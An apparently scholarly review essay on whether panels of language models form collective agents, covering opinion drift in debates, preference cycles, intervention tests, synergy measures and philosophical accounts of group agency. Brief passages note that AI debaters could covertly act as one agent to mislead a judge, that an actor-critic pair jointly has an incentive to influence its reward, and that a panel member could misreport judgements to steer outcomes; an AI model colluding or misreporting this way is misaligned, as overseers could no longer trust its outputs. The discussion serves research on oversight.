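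Models can give up positions much more easily when a researcher has assigned them. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) placed ten copies of a model on opposing sides of an issue. Without discussion, every copy of all five models stayed on its assigned side. With discussion, positions moved closer together in the groups of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and a fifth of the Claude copies switched sides. Groups of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash held their positions. GPT-5.6 Sol was also in Qian's committees, where final answers rarely changed, so it may hold its own opinions more firmly than assigned ones.

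Boresta and colleagues saw a similar loss with assigned roles. Three agents, representing a clinic's intake desk, doctor and scheduler, rated the importance of patients' waiting time, doctors' idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. They then revised their ratings over three rounds, exchanging either scores alone or scores with arguments. These exchanges could erase or even reverse the differences between the roles, while averaging the initial scores preserved them. Discussion could also make the ratings respond less to conditions in the clinic, which would be part of the reason if the group looked steadier across situations.

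### Opinions outside their starting range

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that group members often end a discussion with more extreme opinions than any member held at the start, which could not happen if discussion only averaged their opinions. Three copies of a model diagnosed a patient from a list of symptoms and gave a probability for each likely disease. Over five rounds, each copy saw its own last answer and one neighbour's. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the correct disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, which was higher than any copy's first estimate.

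They explain this with an anchor, a hidden opinion that keeps pulling on an agent:

new opinion = old opinion + α · (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β · (anchor − old opinion)

Suppose an agent and its neighbour both start at 0.6. Averaging alone leaves them there. If both have an anchor of 0.9 and β is 0.34, they move to 0.70 after one round and 0.77 after two, and continue towards 0.9.

In 77 per cent of Llama's runs, at least one copy's probability for the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above the starting range. For Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, the figure was about 25 per cent. The choice of 0.10 matters, because all three models exceeded the range by at least 0.02 in about 75 per cent of runs. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that the evidence for anchors comes from one model, since only Llama's fitted anchors predicted new runs clearly better than averaging did.

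If preferences behave the same way, no weighted average of the members' first answers will predict what the group comes to prefer. But in the formula, the anchor's pull doesn't depend on the neighbour, so even a lone agent that reconsidered its answer five times should drift in the same direction.

### Whether debate removes cycles

No published study up to late 2026 appears to have tested whether a debating group's choices are transitive over a wide set of outcomes. The existing studies use dilemmas that are each judged separately, naming games that offer two words at a time, and debates that mostly concern questions with a correct answer. Their results give mixed evidence on whether a group's choices would be transitive.

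Suppose three members with Condorcet's rankings debate each pair of outcomes in a separate conversation. Every debate starts with a two-to-one split. If each ends in unanimity, and the majority's view prevails 73 to 83 per cent of the time, as in the experiment by Batra and colleagues, the group's three choices will form a cycle 41 to 58 per cent of the time. A simple vote would always produce a cycle, and tossing coins would produce one 25 per cent of the time. Unanimous decisions can't form a cycle when members have fixed rankings, but they can here because members change their minds from one conversation to the next.

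Debate could instead remove the cycle by removing the differences between the members' rankings. If three copies of a model gradually abandon their assigned rankings and return to the model's usual one, the group's choices will follow that ranking. A researcher could check for this by fitting a utility function to the choices the same model makes without an assigned ranking. If that function predicted the group's choices as well as one fitted to those choices directly, the discussion would have given the group no preferences beyond the model's usual ones.

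An experiment of this kind is feasible. Thirty outcomes form 435 pairs, so holding 20 debates on each pair would take 8,700 debates. If three members each answer once and then debate for three rounds, they would give about 104,000 answers. A control condition in which members reflect privately for the same number of rounds would double the number of answers, but without it, a fall in the number of cycles could come from the extra thinking alone.

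## Tests that intervene on the members

A fitted utility function describes what a group chooses with its current members in its current circumstances. It doesn't show how those choices would change if a member changed. To find out, a researcher can alter one member's preferences, predict the group's response and check the prediction.

Suppose three of five members prefer x to y, and the other two prefer y to x. The researcher rewrites the instructions of one of the three so that it now prefers y. The effect depends on how the group decides:

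| How the group decides | Chooses x before the change | Chooses x after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Orchestrator that prefers x and ignores the workers | 100% | 100% |
| Random member | 60% | 40% |

In the second row, the researcher changes a worker. Before the change, the first two groups always make the same choice, so no analysis of those choices could tell the groups apart. A utility function fitted to the earlier choices would still predict x after the change, which is wrong for the vote.

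A researcher can also change what the group's actions lead to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their way of deciding if their actions affected the world differently. A firm meets this definition because it would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that is the right size to block a pipe doesn't, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

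The main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose 25 per cent of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. The mouse therefore gets the cheese 70 per cent of the time if it goes right and 30 per cent of the time if it goes left. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left, while one that merely tends to turn right will keep going right.

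The same test works for a group. Suppose the group picks plan 1, which leads to x, over plan 2, which leads to y. The researcher swaps the two outcomes and tells the members about the change. If the group wants x, it should now pick plan 2.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where the researcher draws its boundary. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it won't adapt if its heater starts cooling the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would cool the room. Likewise, if a developer rewrites an orchestrator's instructions whenever the results are bad, the system that adapts includes the developer.

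### Replacing many agents with one

Hammond and colleagues suggested using causal models of games to look for goals that belong to a group and not to its members. For example, moderation bots that each try only to increase engagement or filter out unpopular posts might together shift users' political views. Jørgensen and colleagues developed such a test, which has four steps:

1. Write a detailed model of the members. It describes what each member does, what follows from it, and how each member's way of deciding would respond to changes elsewhere.
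2. Write a simpler model in which one agent replaces the members.
3. Specify a mapping between the two. One part translates results, such as a thousand votes into a single policy. The other part translates changes, such as a tax on some citizens into a change in their country's utility function.
4. Make a change in the detailed model and the corresponding change in the simpler one. After translation, both models must give the same results with the same probabilities.

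The last step must succeed both when nothing changes and for every change that the mapping covers. If it does, and the agent in the simpler model maximises some utility function, the group counts as a collective agent.

Any behaviour maximises a constant utility function, so Jørgensen and colleagues also require the agent to be non-trivial, meaning that its way of deciding must change in some circumstances.

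They also prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent in the simpler model if every member would keep the same way of deciding whatever changed around it. The proof assumes that every change in the simpler model corresponds to some change in the detailed one, and that the simpler model keeps all the information the members base their choices on. Five programs that look up their votes in fixed tables could therefore produce a perfect fit without forming an agent in this sense.

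### The actor and the critic

The first example is a common design in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. An actor chooses actions, and a critic predicts each action's reward. The actor's objective is to get a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's objective is to predict accurately. Together they behave like one agent that aims for the reward, although neither aims for it directly.

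Suppose action 1 leads to state B 30 per cent of the time and action 2 does so 80 per cent of the time. Otherwise, each leads to state A. State B gives a reward with probability 0.9 and state A with probability 0.2. An accurate critic predicts 0.41 for action 1 and 0.76 for action 2, so the actor takes action 2. If an experimenter swaps the two states' reward probabilities, the predictions become 0.69 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 1. A single agent that maximised reward would also choose action 2 before the swap and action 1 after it.

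Kenton and colleagues had suggested that the pair could be modelled as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two descriptions agree for any reward probabilities and any effects of the actions. This matters for safety because the pair as a whole has an incentive to influence the state, which determines the reward. However, when applied to each part separately, a standard method for finding an agent's incentives suggests that neither part has this incentive.

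The proof assumes that the critic's predictions are exactly right. It also covers only changes that can be represented in the simpler model, which omits the critic. If someone tampered with the critic so that it always overrated action 1, the actor would take action 1 whatever the rewards were, and the simpler model could not represent this. The pair therefore counts as one agent when its environment changes, but not when one of its parts is damaged.

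Two agents that share a goal don't necessarily behave as one agent. In another of the paper's examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Both choosing 0 is stable, because neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick 1 twice, so the one-agent model wrongly rules out that outcome. The model would be right if each agent assumed that the other would respond to its choice. Five language models with identical preferences could therefore fail the test of Jørgensen and colleagues if they couldn't coordinate. By contrast, the procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to identify agents merges any two that share a utility function, which they regard as a flaw to fix.

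### Countries as agents

To see how well the one-agent description works under different voting rules, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

U = a·q − b·q² − d·Q²

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the total for all five. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers intervened by lowering a by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might.

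They compared three voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions, payments give them a reason to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country chooses the median of citizens' preferred levels. Under random dictatorship, a randomly drawn citizen chooses the level.

In the simpler model, each country is one agent with a utility function of the same form, with its own values A, B and D. The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to convert the changes in the 1,000 citizens' preferences into a change in each country's ratio A/B, then tested it on 500 new interventions. The baseline predicted that pollution would stay at its level from before the intervention; for the third rule, that level was averaged over possible dictators. The errors are summed over the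 five countries and averaged over the test interventions.

| Measure | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the one-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Improvement | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

Several features of the simulation make it only weak evidence that the first two rules turn a country into something like an agent and that the third does not.

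The first rule was bound to succeed, because a sum of quadratic utilities is also quadratic, so a country that maximises the total has exactly the form the simpler model assumes. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge this and use the rule to check their method. The remaining error of 0.062 comes from imperfect training. Median voting is a better test because the median citizen can change from one intervention to the next, but that citizen's utility also has the assumed form. Testing citizens whose utilities have a different form would show how much the results depend on this match.

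The random dictator rule does badly mainly because the dictators are drawn at random. Once they are known, each country acts exactly as one citizen would, and the assumed form fits perfectly. But no model can use the citizens' preferences alone to predict who will be drawn, so even the baseline's error is almost four times as large as for the other rules. The formal test requires only that the probabilities match, not that each choice is predicted correctly. A country could meet that requirement if it were modelled as an agent that draws a new utility function for each decision, just as a single chooser with varying preferences can match the choice data of a group under the random-member rule.

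The baseline is also easy to beat because it ignores the intervention. A fairer baseline would predict pollution from the average change in each country's citizens, without treating the country as an agent.

The most serious problem is the freedom of the mapping. In the simpler model, the countries' choices satisfy

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)·Q

and therefore A/B = 2(q + (D/B)·Q). Whatever the five pollution levels turn out to be, there are five values of A/B that reproduce them exactly. The network also sees the changes for all 1,000 citizens when it sets each country's value. It could therefore learn to predict pollution directly and express its predictions as utilities. Testing it on new interventions shows that it learned a real pattern, but not that the pattern has anything to do with agency. It would be a stronger test to let each country's utility depend only on its own citizens. Changes in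 one country could then affect another only through the second country's response to pollution, as they should if both are agents.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a similar problem in research that maps the inner workings of neural networks to simple algorithms. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, their mappings matched untrained language models to an algorithm for a grammatical task, with 100 per cent accuracy under interventions. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear mappings. Jørgensen and colleagues set no general limit and argue that any limit should depend on the application.

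They tested no language models, but they suggest some uses. One is in AI debates, where the debaters are supposed to expose each other's errors to a judge. If the debaters worked together as one agent with another goal, the judge could no longer rely on them.

In a group of language models, a researcher could change one member's assigned ranking, confirm that the member follows it when asked alone, and then predict the group's new choices. The researcher should compare predictions from a model that treats the group as one agent with predictions made by applying the decision rule to the members' separate answers. If both are equally accurate, the one-agent model may still save effort, but it explains nothing beyond what the members and the rule already explain.

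### Synergy in a guessing game

Another line of research does test language models, but it measures coordination instead of looking for a utility function. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies groups of ten agents playing a guessing game. In each round, every agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know the size of the group. They learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

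Agents do badly in this game when they think alike. If the target is 83 and all ten guess 8, the total is 80, and if they all guess 9, it is 90. They can win only by guessing different numbers, for example if seven guess 8 and three guess 9.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended starting from the middle of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

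The main measure is synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and we want to know whether the coins match. One coin tells us nothing about this, but both together settle it, so all the information is synergistic. If the second person instead copied the first person's coin, and we wanted to know how it landed, either would be enough and the information would be redundant. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, give the general formula for two sources:

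total information = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

The data determine the total information and the information from each source alone, but these three quantities are not enough to calculate all four parts. Researchers must therefore choose a definition of redundancy, and the amount of synergy depends on that choice.

Riedl used two tests of synergy. One asks how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses, beyond what either reveals alone. The other uses the group's error, the difference between the total and the target:

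score = (information in the current error about the next error) − (sum of the information in each agent's guess about the next error)

A positive score means that the total predicts its own future better than the separate guesses do.

The typical score on the second test was above zero under all three prompts, after corrections for chance and for trends over time. Only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the usual 5 per cent level, so the evidence comes from combining many groups. On the first test, 37 per cent of groups passed with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the third prompt.

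Under the third prompt, agents' guesses differed more consistently from one another than under the other prompts. Only under this prompt did the guesses of three agents together predict the group's next error. But they predicted it no better than the guesses of the best pair among the three, so this was mostly alignment between pairs.

Agents can score above zero on the second test without taking account of one another. Suppose three agents share only a feedback signal. Each guesses high or low at random, and the total is too high whenever at least two guess high. All three then adjust to the feedback, which determines whether the next total is too high or too low. The current error therefore provides one bit of information about the next one. Each agent's guess provides only 0.19 bits, which adds up to 0.57 for the three, so the score is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43.

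Riedl tried to rule out this kind of explanation by comparing the groups with simulated agents that respond to feedback without considering others. The second test was still positive, but the simulated agents follow a fixed rule, so they lack the random variation that produces the score in the example. The first test was less robust. When Riedl sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, only groups with the third prompt passed against the simulated agents. With a simpler correction for time trends, those groups failed and the others passed.

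Success rates for GPT-4.1 didn't differ significantly between the prompts. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but groups with both did better, which Riedl interprets as a shared aim combined with complementary roles. The estimated benefit of the third prompt through increased synergy fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

Four other models, all now old, gave broadly similar but uneven results. Llama 3.1 8B won at most 14 per cent of its games, while Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 won between 51 and 75 per cent. Qwen3 agents sometimes reasoned in circles about what the other agents were doing. Riedl reduced this by telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

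### Coordination without a goal

Even a reliable measure of synergy would not show that a group has a goal. Suppose a group chooses x when two members' coin tosses match and y when they don't. The choice depends on the members in a purely synergistic way, but the group has no preference between x and y. Riedl warns against taking synergy as evidence of sophisticated thought, since it also occurs in much simpler systems, such as models of how behaviour spreads through a population.

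A group can also have stable preferences without synergy. Five identical copies of a model that always give the same answer are redundant, since you can tell the group's choice from any one of them. Riedl and Rosas note that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can't produce synergy. Yet if the model's preferences are coherent, a utility function will fit the group's choices perfectly. Synergy and a good fit are therefore evidence of different things, and a group can have either without the other.

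Riedl and Rosas also distinguish detecting synergy from identifying its causes and from using it to predict or control a system. The guessing game goes beyond detection in one respect, because Riedl assigned the prompts at random and could attribute differences between the groups to the prompts. But every agent had instructions to help reach the target, so a group that pursued it showed no goal beyond the one its members already had.

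A researcher could test the group for a preference by letting it choose between two targets with different consequences, such as donations to different charities, and then swapping the consequences. If the group prefers one of the donations, it should switch targets. Its synergy could be the same with either target.

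## What a good fit says about being one agent

Suppose a panel of five language models votes on pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and a utility function fitted to some of the panel's decisions predicts 95 per cent of the rest. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle whether the panel is one agent, because philosophers disagree about what it takes to have preferences.

### Agency as predictability

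*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional strategy. An observer treats a system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. Philosophers call this view interpretivism.

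Dennett does not count a lectern as having beliefs and desires, because attributing them to it adds no predictive power. Without this requirement, attributing beliefs and desires might seem to work on everything. A lectern behaves exactly as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there, but everyone already knew that it would stay put, and chose those beliefs and desires to match.

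A fitted utility function adds predictive power, because nobody knows in advance how a panel of models will choose between a kayak and a parrot. But someone who knows how each member votes could predict the choice by counting the votes, without treating the panel as an agent. On Dennett's view, the panel could still be an agent. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics. They would still miss a real pattern, because the broker could have ordered the same 500 shares with countless other movements of the fingers and voice, and the market would have responded the same way.

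A panel would show a similar pattern if it had a preference that survived changes to its parts, as a company may pursue a plan after its founders leave. A researcher could replace a member or change the speaking order and see whether the panel still chooses x. Replacing a member tests little if the new member also prefers x. If the verdict depends on who speaks first, as it did in some of Sachdeva and van Nuenen's debates, a description of the members and the speaking order will predict the verdict better than a description of the panel's preferences.

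Interpretivists can also disagree about how much the rival explanation matters. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) attributes beliefs and desires to a system if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. The paper argues that this hypothesis gives an easier explanation of how language models use newly invented names than their implementation details do. It adds that such explanations are less useful for machines with transparent workings, such as thermostats. A majority vote among members with known rankings is about as transparent as a thermostat. An interpretivist therefore has more reason to call a panel an agent if it decides by long debate, which is less transparent, than if it decides by such a vote, even if a utility function fits both panels equally well.

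The usual experiments also sample a narrow range of behaviour, since every choice is between two texts. Jonathan Bennett argues in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that we should use concepts such as wanting only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. A panel would meet this condition if it picked a new clinic in forced choices, gave the clinic most of its budget and looked for another site when the first one flooded. Even a single model's choices can be fitted well without meeting this condition. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, the rankings predicted the models' choices but not how well the models worked.

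### Preferences as causes

Dennett compares the opposing view, realism, to medical diagnosis. For a realist, whether someone has a belief, like whether they have a virus, is a fact about what is inside them, and behaviour is only evidence of it. A realist would say that the panel prefers x only if something in it represents the value of x and helps produce the choice.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) splits the question for single models into whether they have internal representations of the world and whether they have robust dispositions to act. It finds support for the first in research on the models' inner workings. The linear probes of Mazeika and colleagues also provide evidence about representation, but only within one model at a time. If five copies of that model vote, each copy has its own similar representation of the outcomes rather than sharing one with the others.

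But a group could have a shared state, because language agents can store their goals as text. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a philosophical paper with the same title as the study by Ren and colleagues, discusses agents built by Park and colleagues. One agent's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the agents consider their goals when deciding whether to pay attention to something new.

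The members of a panel could likewise keep a shared list of priorities that they all read before voting and can revise together. Suppose editing this list changed the panel's choices as predicted, while editing one member's private instructions had little effect. A realist would then have good reason to attribute the preference to the panel. But if a developer had written the list and the members only obeyed it, the preference might be the developer's instead. We couldn't tell any of these arrangements from five like-minded copies by looking at the choices alone.

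### Groups with their own judgements

Christian List and Philip Pettit count a group as an agent only if it forms its own attitudes, acts on them and keeps them consistent. Their best-known argument concerns the discursive dilemma, in which majority voting gives a group inconsistent judgements even though each member's judgements are consistent.

Suppose three models must decide whether to release a software update. They agree to release it if and only if it fixes a fault and breaks nothing else.

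| Member | Does it fix the fault? | Does it leave everything else working? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A group can accept each of two premises by majority vote and still reject the conclusion that follows from them. In a group of three, this would happen in 6 of the 64 possible cases, or 9.4 per cent, if each member were equally likely to answer yes or no to each premise, independently of the others. For very large groups the figure approaches 25 per cent, because both premises win a majority about a quarter of the time, and the conclusion almost always loses since only about a quarter of the members accept both premises.

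The panel can avoid the inconsistency by voting only on the premises and deducing the conclusion. It will then release the update, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If it votes on the conclusion instead, it will hold the update back and must reject a premise that most members accept. Either way, a consistent panel must make at least one judgement that most of its members reject. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can't always match the majority's, and that a group which keeps its attitudes rational has, in this sense, a mind of its own.

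A utility function fitted to the panel's choices would not capture any of this. A panel that votes on the conclusion always chooses to hold the update back, and a panel that votes on the premises always chooses to release it, so a utility function fits either set of choices perfectly. The fit doesn't show whether the panel's reasons support its choice, or what the panel would do if someone pointed out that they don't.

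Individualists reply that this involves nothing beyond the members and their procedure. Kirk Ludwig, for example, holds that each member of a voting group has a conditional intention to support whatever the majority favours. Anyone who knows the members' judgements and the rule for combining them can work out the result, even when the rule is to vote on premises.

The rule also gives members a reason to misreport their judgements. If member 2 wants to stop the release, it can deny that the update fixes the fault. Two of the three members then reject that premise, so the panel holds the update back. The panel's judgements are now consistent, but we have to refer to member 2's aim to explain why the panel denies that the update fixes the fault.

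*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests List and Pettit's account with decisions of the US Supreme Court. In some cases, most of the judges supported a result and a rationale for it, but only minorities supported the premises behind the rationale. The paper argues that if the Court had a mind of its own, later judges should give those premises as much force as the rationale. If they gave the rationale more force, the Court's attitudes would look like those of its majority. The study found no gap between the Court's attitudes and its members'. It concludes that such dilemmas raise questions about how to design institutions, not about whether groups have minds.

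This is good evidence against one application of the theory. But the Court may be an unusually bad candidate for a group mind, because it votes on results and publishes its members' separate opinions. List and Pettit could answer that an institution that doesn't correct its inconsistencies fails their conditions, while a panel that votes on premises and checks its conclusions might meet them.

Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency. One is purposive flexibility, the pursuit of goals in changing circumstances. The others concern the members' acquiescence, authorising and constructing a voice for the group, and the capacity for commitment. A group could show purposive flexibility without the rest, so on this account something can behave like an agent without being a group agent. Forced-choice experiments reveal little about commitment. If each question comes in a fresh conversation,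 the panel never has to keep an earlier promise.

This view differs sharply from a purely behavioural one in how it treats markets. List and Pettit deny that a market has attitudes, because the dispositions of individual investors explain everything it does. Jørgensen and colleagues, who judge agency by predictive success, include a market of buyers and sellers among the groups to which we might ascribe collective agency, although its participants have different aims and no leader.

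Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, also raises a puzzle about how a group could become an agent on Pettit's account. Individuals are supposed to become a group agent by starting to reason collectively, but taking that step seems to require an agent already. A panel of models may avoid the puzzle, because a developer can impose a procedure for collective reasoning from outside. But then it is less clear that the group, rather than the developer, keeps the group's judgements consistent.

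### Whether every behaviour maximises some utility function

All these views assume that a good fit is hard to achieve, which some critics have questioned. Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Since some behaviour has no goal, maximising a utility function can't be enough to have a goal. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that only twitches. Its behaviour perfectly fits a utility function that assigns 1 to each twitch it makes and 0 to anything else it might have done.

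The same trick works on a cycle. Suppose a group chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. No utility function over A, B and C fits these choices, but one will fit if the description of each outcome includes the alternative:

| Question | Chosen, with a utility of 1 | Rejected, with a utility of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | A when B was available | B when A was available |
| B or C | B when C was available | C when B was available |
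| A or C | C when A was available | A when C was available |

Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the list of outcomes before asking any questions. "You receive a kayak" has the same utility whatever the alternative is, so a cycle counts against the fit. There are 2 to the power of 124,750 ways to answer every pair from a list of 500 outcomes, but only about 2 to the power of 3,767 of them are consistent with a ranking of the outcomes.

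Testing the utilities on pairs left out of the fitting provides a second safeguard. If each outcome's description included its alternative, the 500 outcomes would become 249,500, and each would occur in only one pair. The utilities could then match every answer used in the fitting, but they could not predict the answers for the remaining pairs, whose outcomes would not have appeared in the fitting. The objection therefore shows that some utility function always exists, but it does not show that a fixed list of outcomes will always yield one that predicts new choices.

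The list can also be too coarse. Suppose a couple take turns choosing where to eat, and one always picks Italian and the other Thai. A researcher who lists only "Italian" and "Thai" will record an even split and may conclude that the couple are indifferent. Adding where they went last time makes their choices perfectly predictable, including on evenings not used in the fitting. A finer description can therefore capture a real pattern, and held-out choices help to show whether it does. A group of models that took turns in order to be fair to its members would look equally disorderly if the list left out past decisions.

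The claim can be testable without being about goals, since the program that picks outcomes alphabetically would pass any held-out test. A comment on Shah's post describes an agent whose only desire is to avoid planning and act at random, and concludes that we need a separate argument that outcomes matter to the agent. Training could provide that argument, since developers often reward models for the results they achieve. *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* also accepts Shah's argument as technically sound, but holds that it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts describes this connection as a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, not a guarantee of it.

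### Whether an agent needs a utility function

The opposite inference is that a system isn't an agent if utility functions fit its choices poorly. Its main support is the claim that any agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. Capable agents should avoid such strategies, so a capable system that no utility function fits might seem not to be an agent.

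The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that agents are liable to pursue dominated strategies unless they can be represented as maximizing expected utility, although many writers on AI safety have cited theorems for this claim. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an expected-utility representation exists exactly when an agent's preferences over lotteries are complete, transitive and meet two further conditions. Their theorem isn't about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments are about guaranteed losses, but they constrain only how confident an agent is in its beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

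That leaves informal arguments that agents with incomplete preferences will end up worse off. Suppose a group can build a clinic with ten rooms, a clinic with nine, or a school. All its members prefer ten rooms to nine, but they disagree about the school, so the group has no preference between the school and either clinic. It starts with a plan for the ten-room clinic, swaps it for the school, and then swaps the school for the nine-room clinic. Neither swap went against the group's preferences, but every member likes the nine-room clinic less than the original plan.

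Thornley's solution is a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. The group may keep the school after giving up ten rooms, but it may not accept nine rooms. The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided the agent knows which offers are coming, can reason backwards from them and has transitive strict preferences. So an agent can have incomplete preferences, and therefore no utility function, without being open to this kind of exploitation.

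Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book defends money-pump arguments, objects that the past shouldn't matter. Once the group holds the school, it can no longer get the ten-room clinic, so it has no new reason to refuse nine rooms. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's principle is about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI is about what advanced agents will do. These agents might follow the policy whether or not they have a reason to at each step.

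Shah objects that there are such theorems, and proves a simple one. If an agent has a price for every swap, and no loop of swaps can drain its money, its preferences can't form a cycle. Thornley accepts the proof but points out that it rules out only cycles. It also assumes completeness, because an agent that has a price for every swap has compared every pair of options. *Why Not Subagents?* offers a different reply, that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to complete them, as the two pizza buyers do with their contract.

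Thornley's point about the theorems holds despite these replies, but it doesn't settle how often capable agents will have incomplete preferences. He also concedes that an agent following his policy may come to act as if its preferences were complete once it has turned down enough options, though this could take a very long time or never happen. A group could therefore become easier to fit with a utility function as it turns down more options, even if no member changes its mind. But the group could follow the policy only if it remembered which options it had turned down, and a panel that answers each question in a new conversation can't remember them.

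### One agent with a poor fit

People are the clearest examples of single agents whose choices a utility function can fit badly. A smoker may throw away a packet of cigarettes in the morning and buy another in the evening. A single ranking of smoking and not smoking would predict these choices badly, but few would conclude that the smoker is two people. The smoker remembers the morning's decision, regrets breaking it and may ask a friend to hide the cigarettes. These connections between the conflicting choices are evidence of one agent, but a table of pairwise answers doesn't include them.

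The views explain such cases differently. A realist can say that the smoker has two conflicting desires and sometimes acts on one, sometimes on the other. Dennett holds that when people's attitudes contradict one another, there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs and desires they have, and two interpretations may predict their behaviour equally well. He still treats them as agents, because the strategy works on most of what they do. List and Pettit judge a group by whether it tries to resolve such a conflict. A group that recognised a mistake and changed its policy would fit badly if a researcher pooled its choices from before and after the change, even though the correction is evidence of agency.

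A poor fit can also come from errors in acting on a preference. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ways to predict the held-out choices of models that had instructions about what to prioritise. Estimating preferences and decision-making flaws together predicted the choices better than assuming that a model acted optimally on its instructions, and better than keeping the instructed preferences and estimating only the flaws. A researcher who leaves out decision errors may blame the preferences for mistakes made in applying them. The same applies to a panel whose members agree on what they want but misread one another's messages.

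### Further evidence

Additional evidence would carry different weight on each view:

| Evidence | Interpretivists | Realists | List and Pettit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's preferences stay stable over time | Strong, if they predict many kinds of behaviour | Weak, unless one lasting state explains it | Useful, especially if the membership changes |
| The group corrects its inconsistencies | Useful, because rational agents do this | Useful, if it helps to locate the cause | Central |
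| The group responds sensibly to new information | Strong | Useful, if the same goal guides each response | Expected of any agent |
| The members share a mechanism | Not required | Central | A shared procedure matters more than a shared state |

Stable preferences are weaker evidence of being one agent for language models than for people or companies. A model whose weights never change will tend to give the same answers next year, and so will a panel of such models. Stability would be stronger evidence if the panel kept its preferences while a developer replaced its members one by one with models that ranked the outcomes differently.

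A researcher could test whether a panel corrects itself by asking it about the two premises and the conclusion about the software update in separate conversations, then showing it any inconsistency in its answers. If the panel has its own judgements, it should revise one of them and keep to the revision when related questions come up later. The researcher should also show each member, alone, the inconsistencies in its own answers, because a single model may correct itself just as well.

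A researcher can test how closely the members are connected by giving new information to only one of them. Suppose all five members prefer the clinic to the school, and one then learns that the clinic's site floods every spring. If a random member decides, the panel will switch to the school about 20 per cent of the time. If the members vote without talking, it will never switch. If they discuss the choice first, the informed member may persuade the others, and the panel may switch every time, as one person would after learning the same fact. An interpretivist could take that result as good evidence that the panel acts as one agent. A realist would still want to know whether the panel now had a single belief about the flooding or just five members who had each heard about it.
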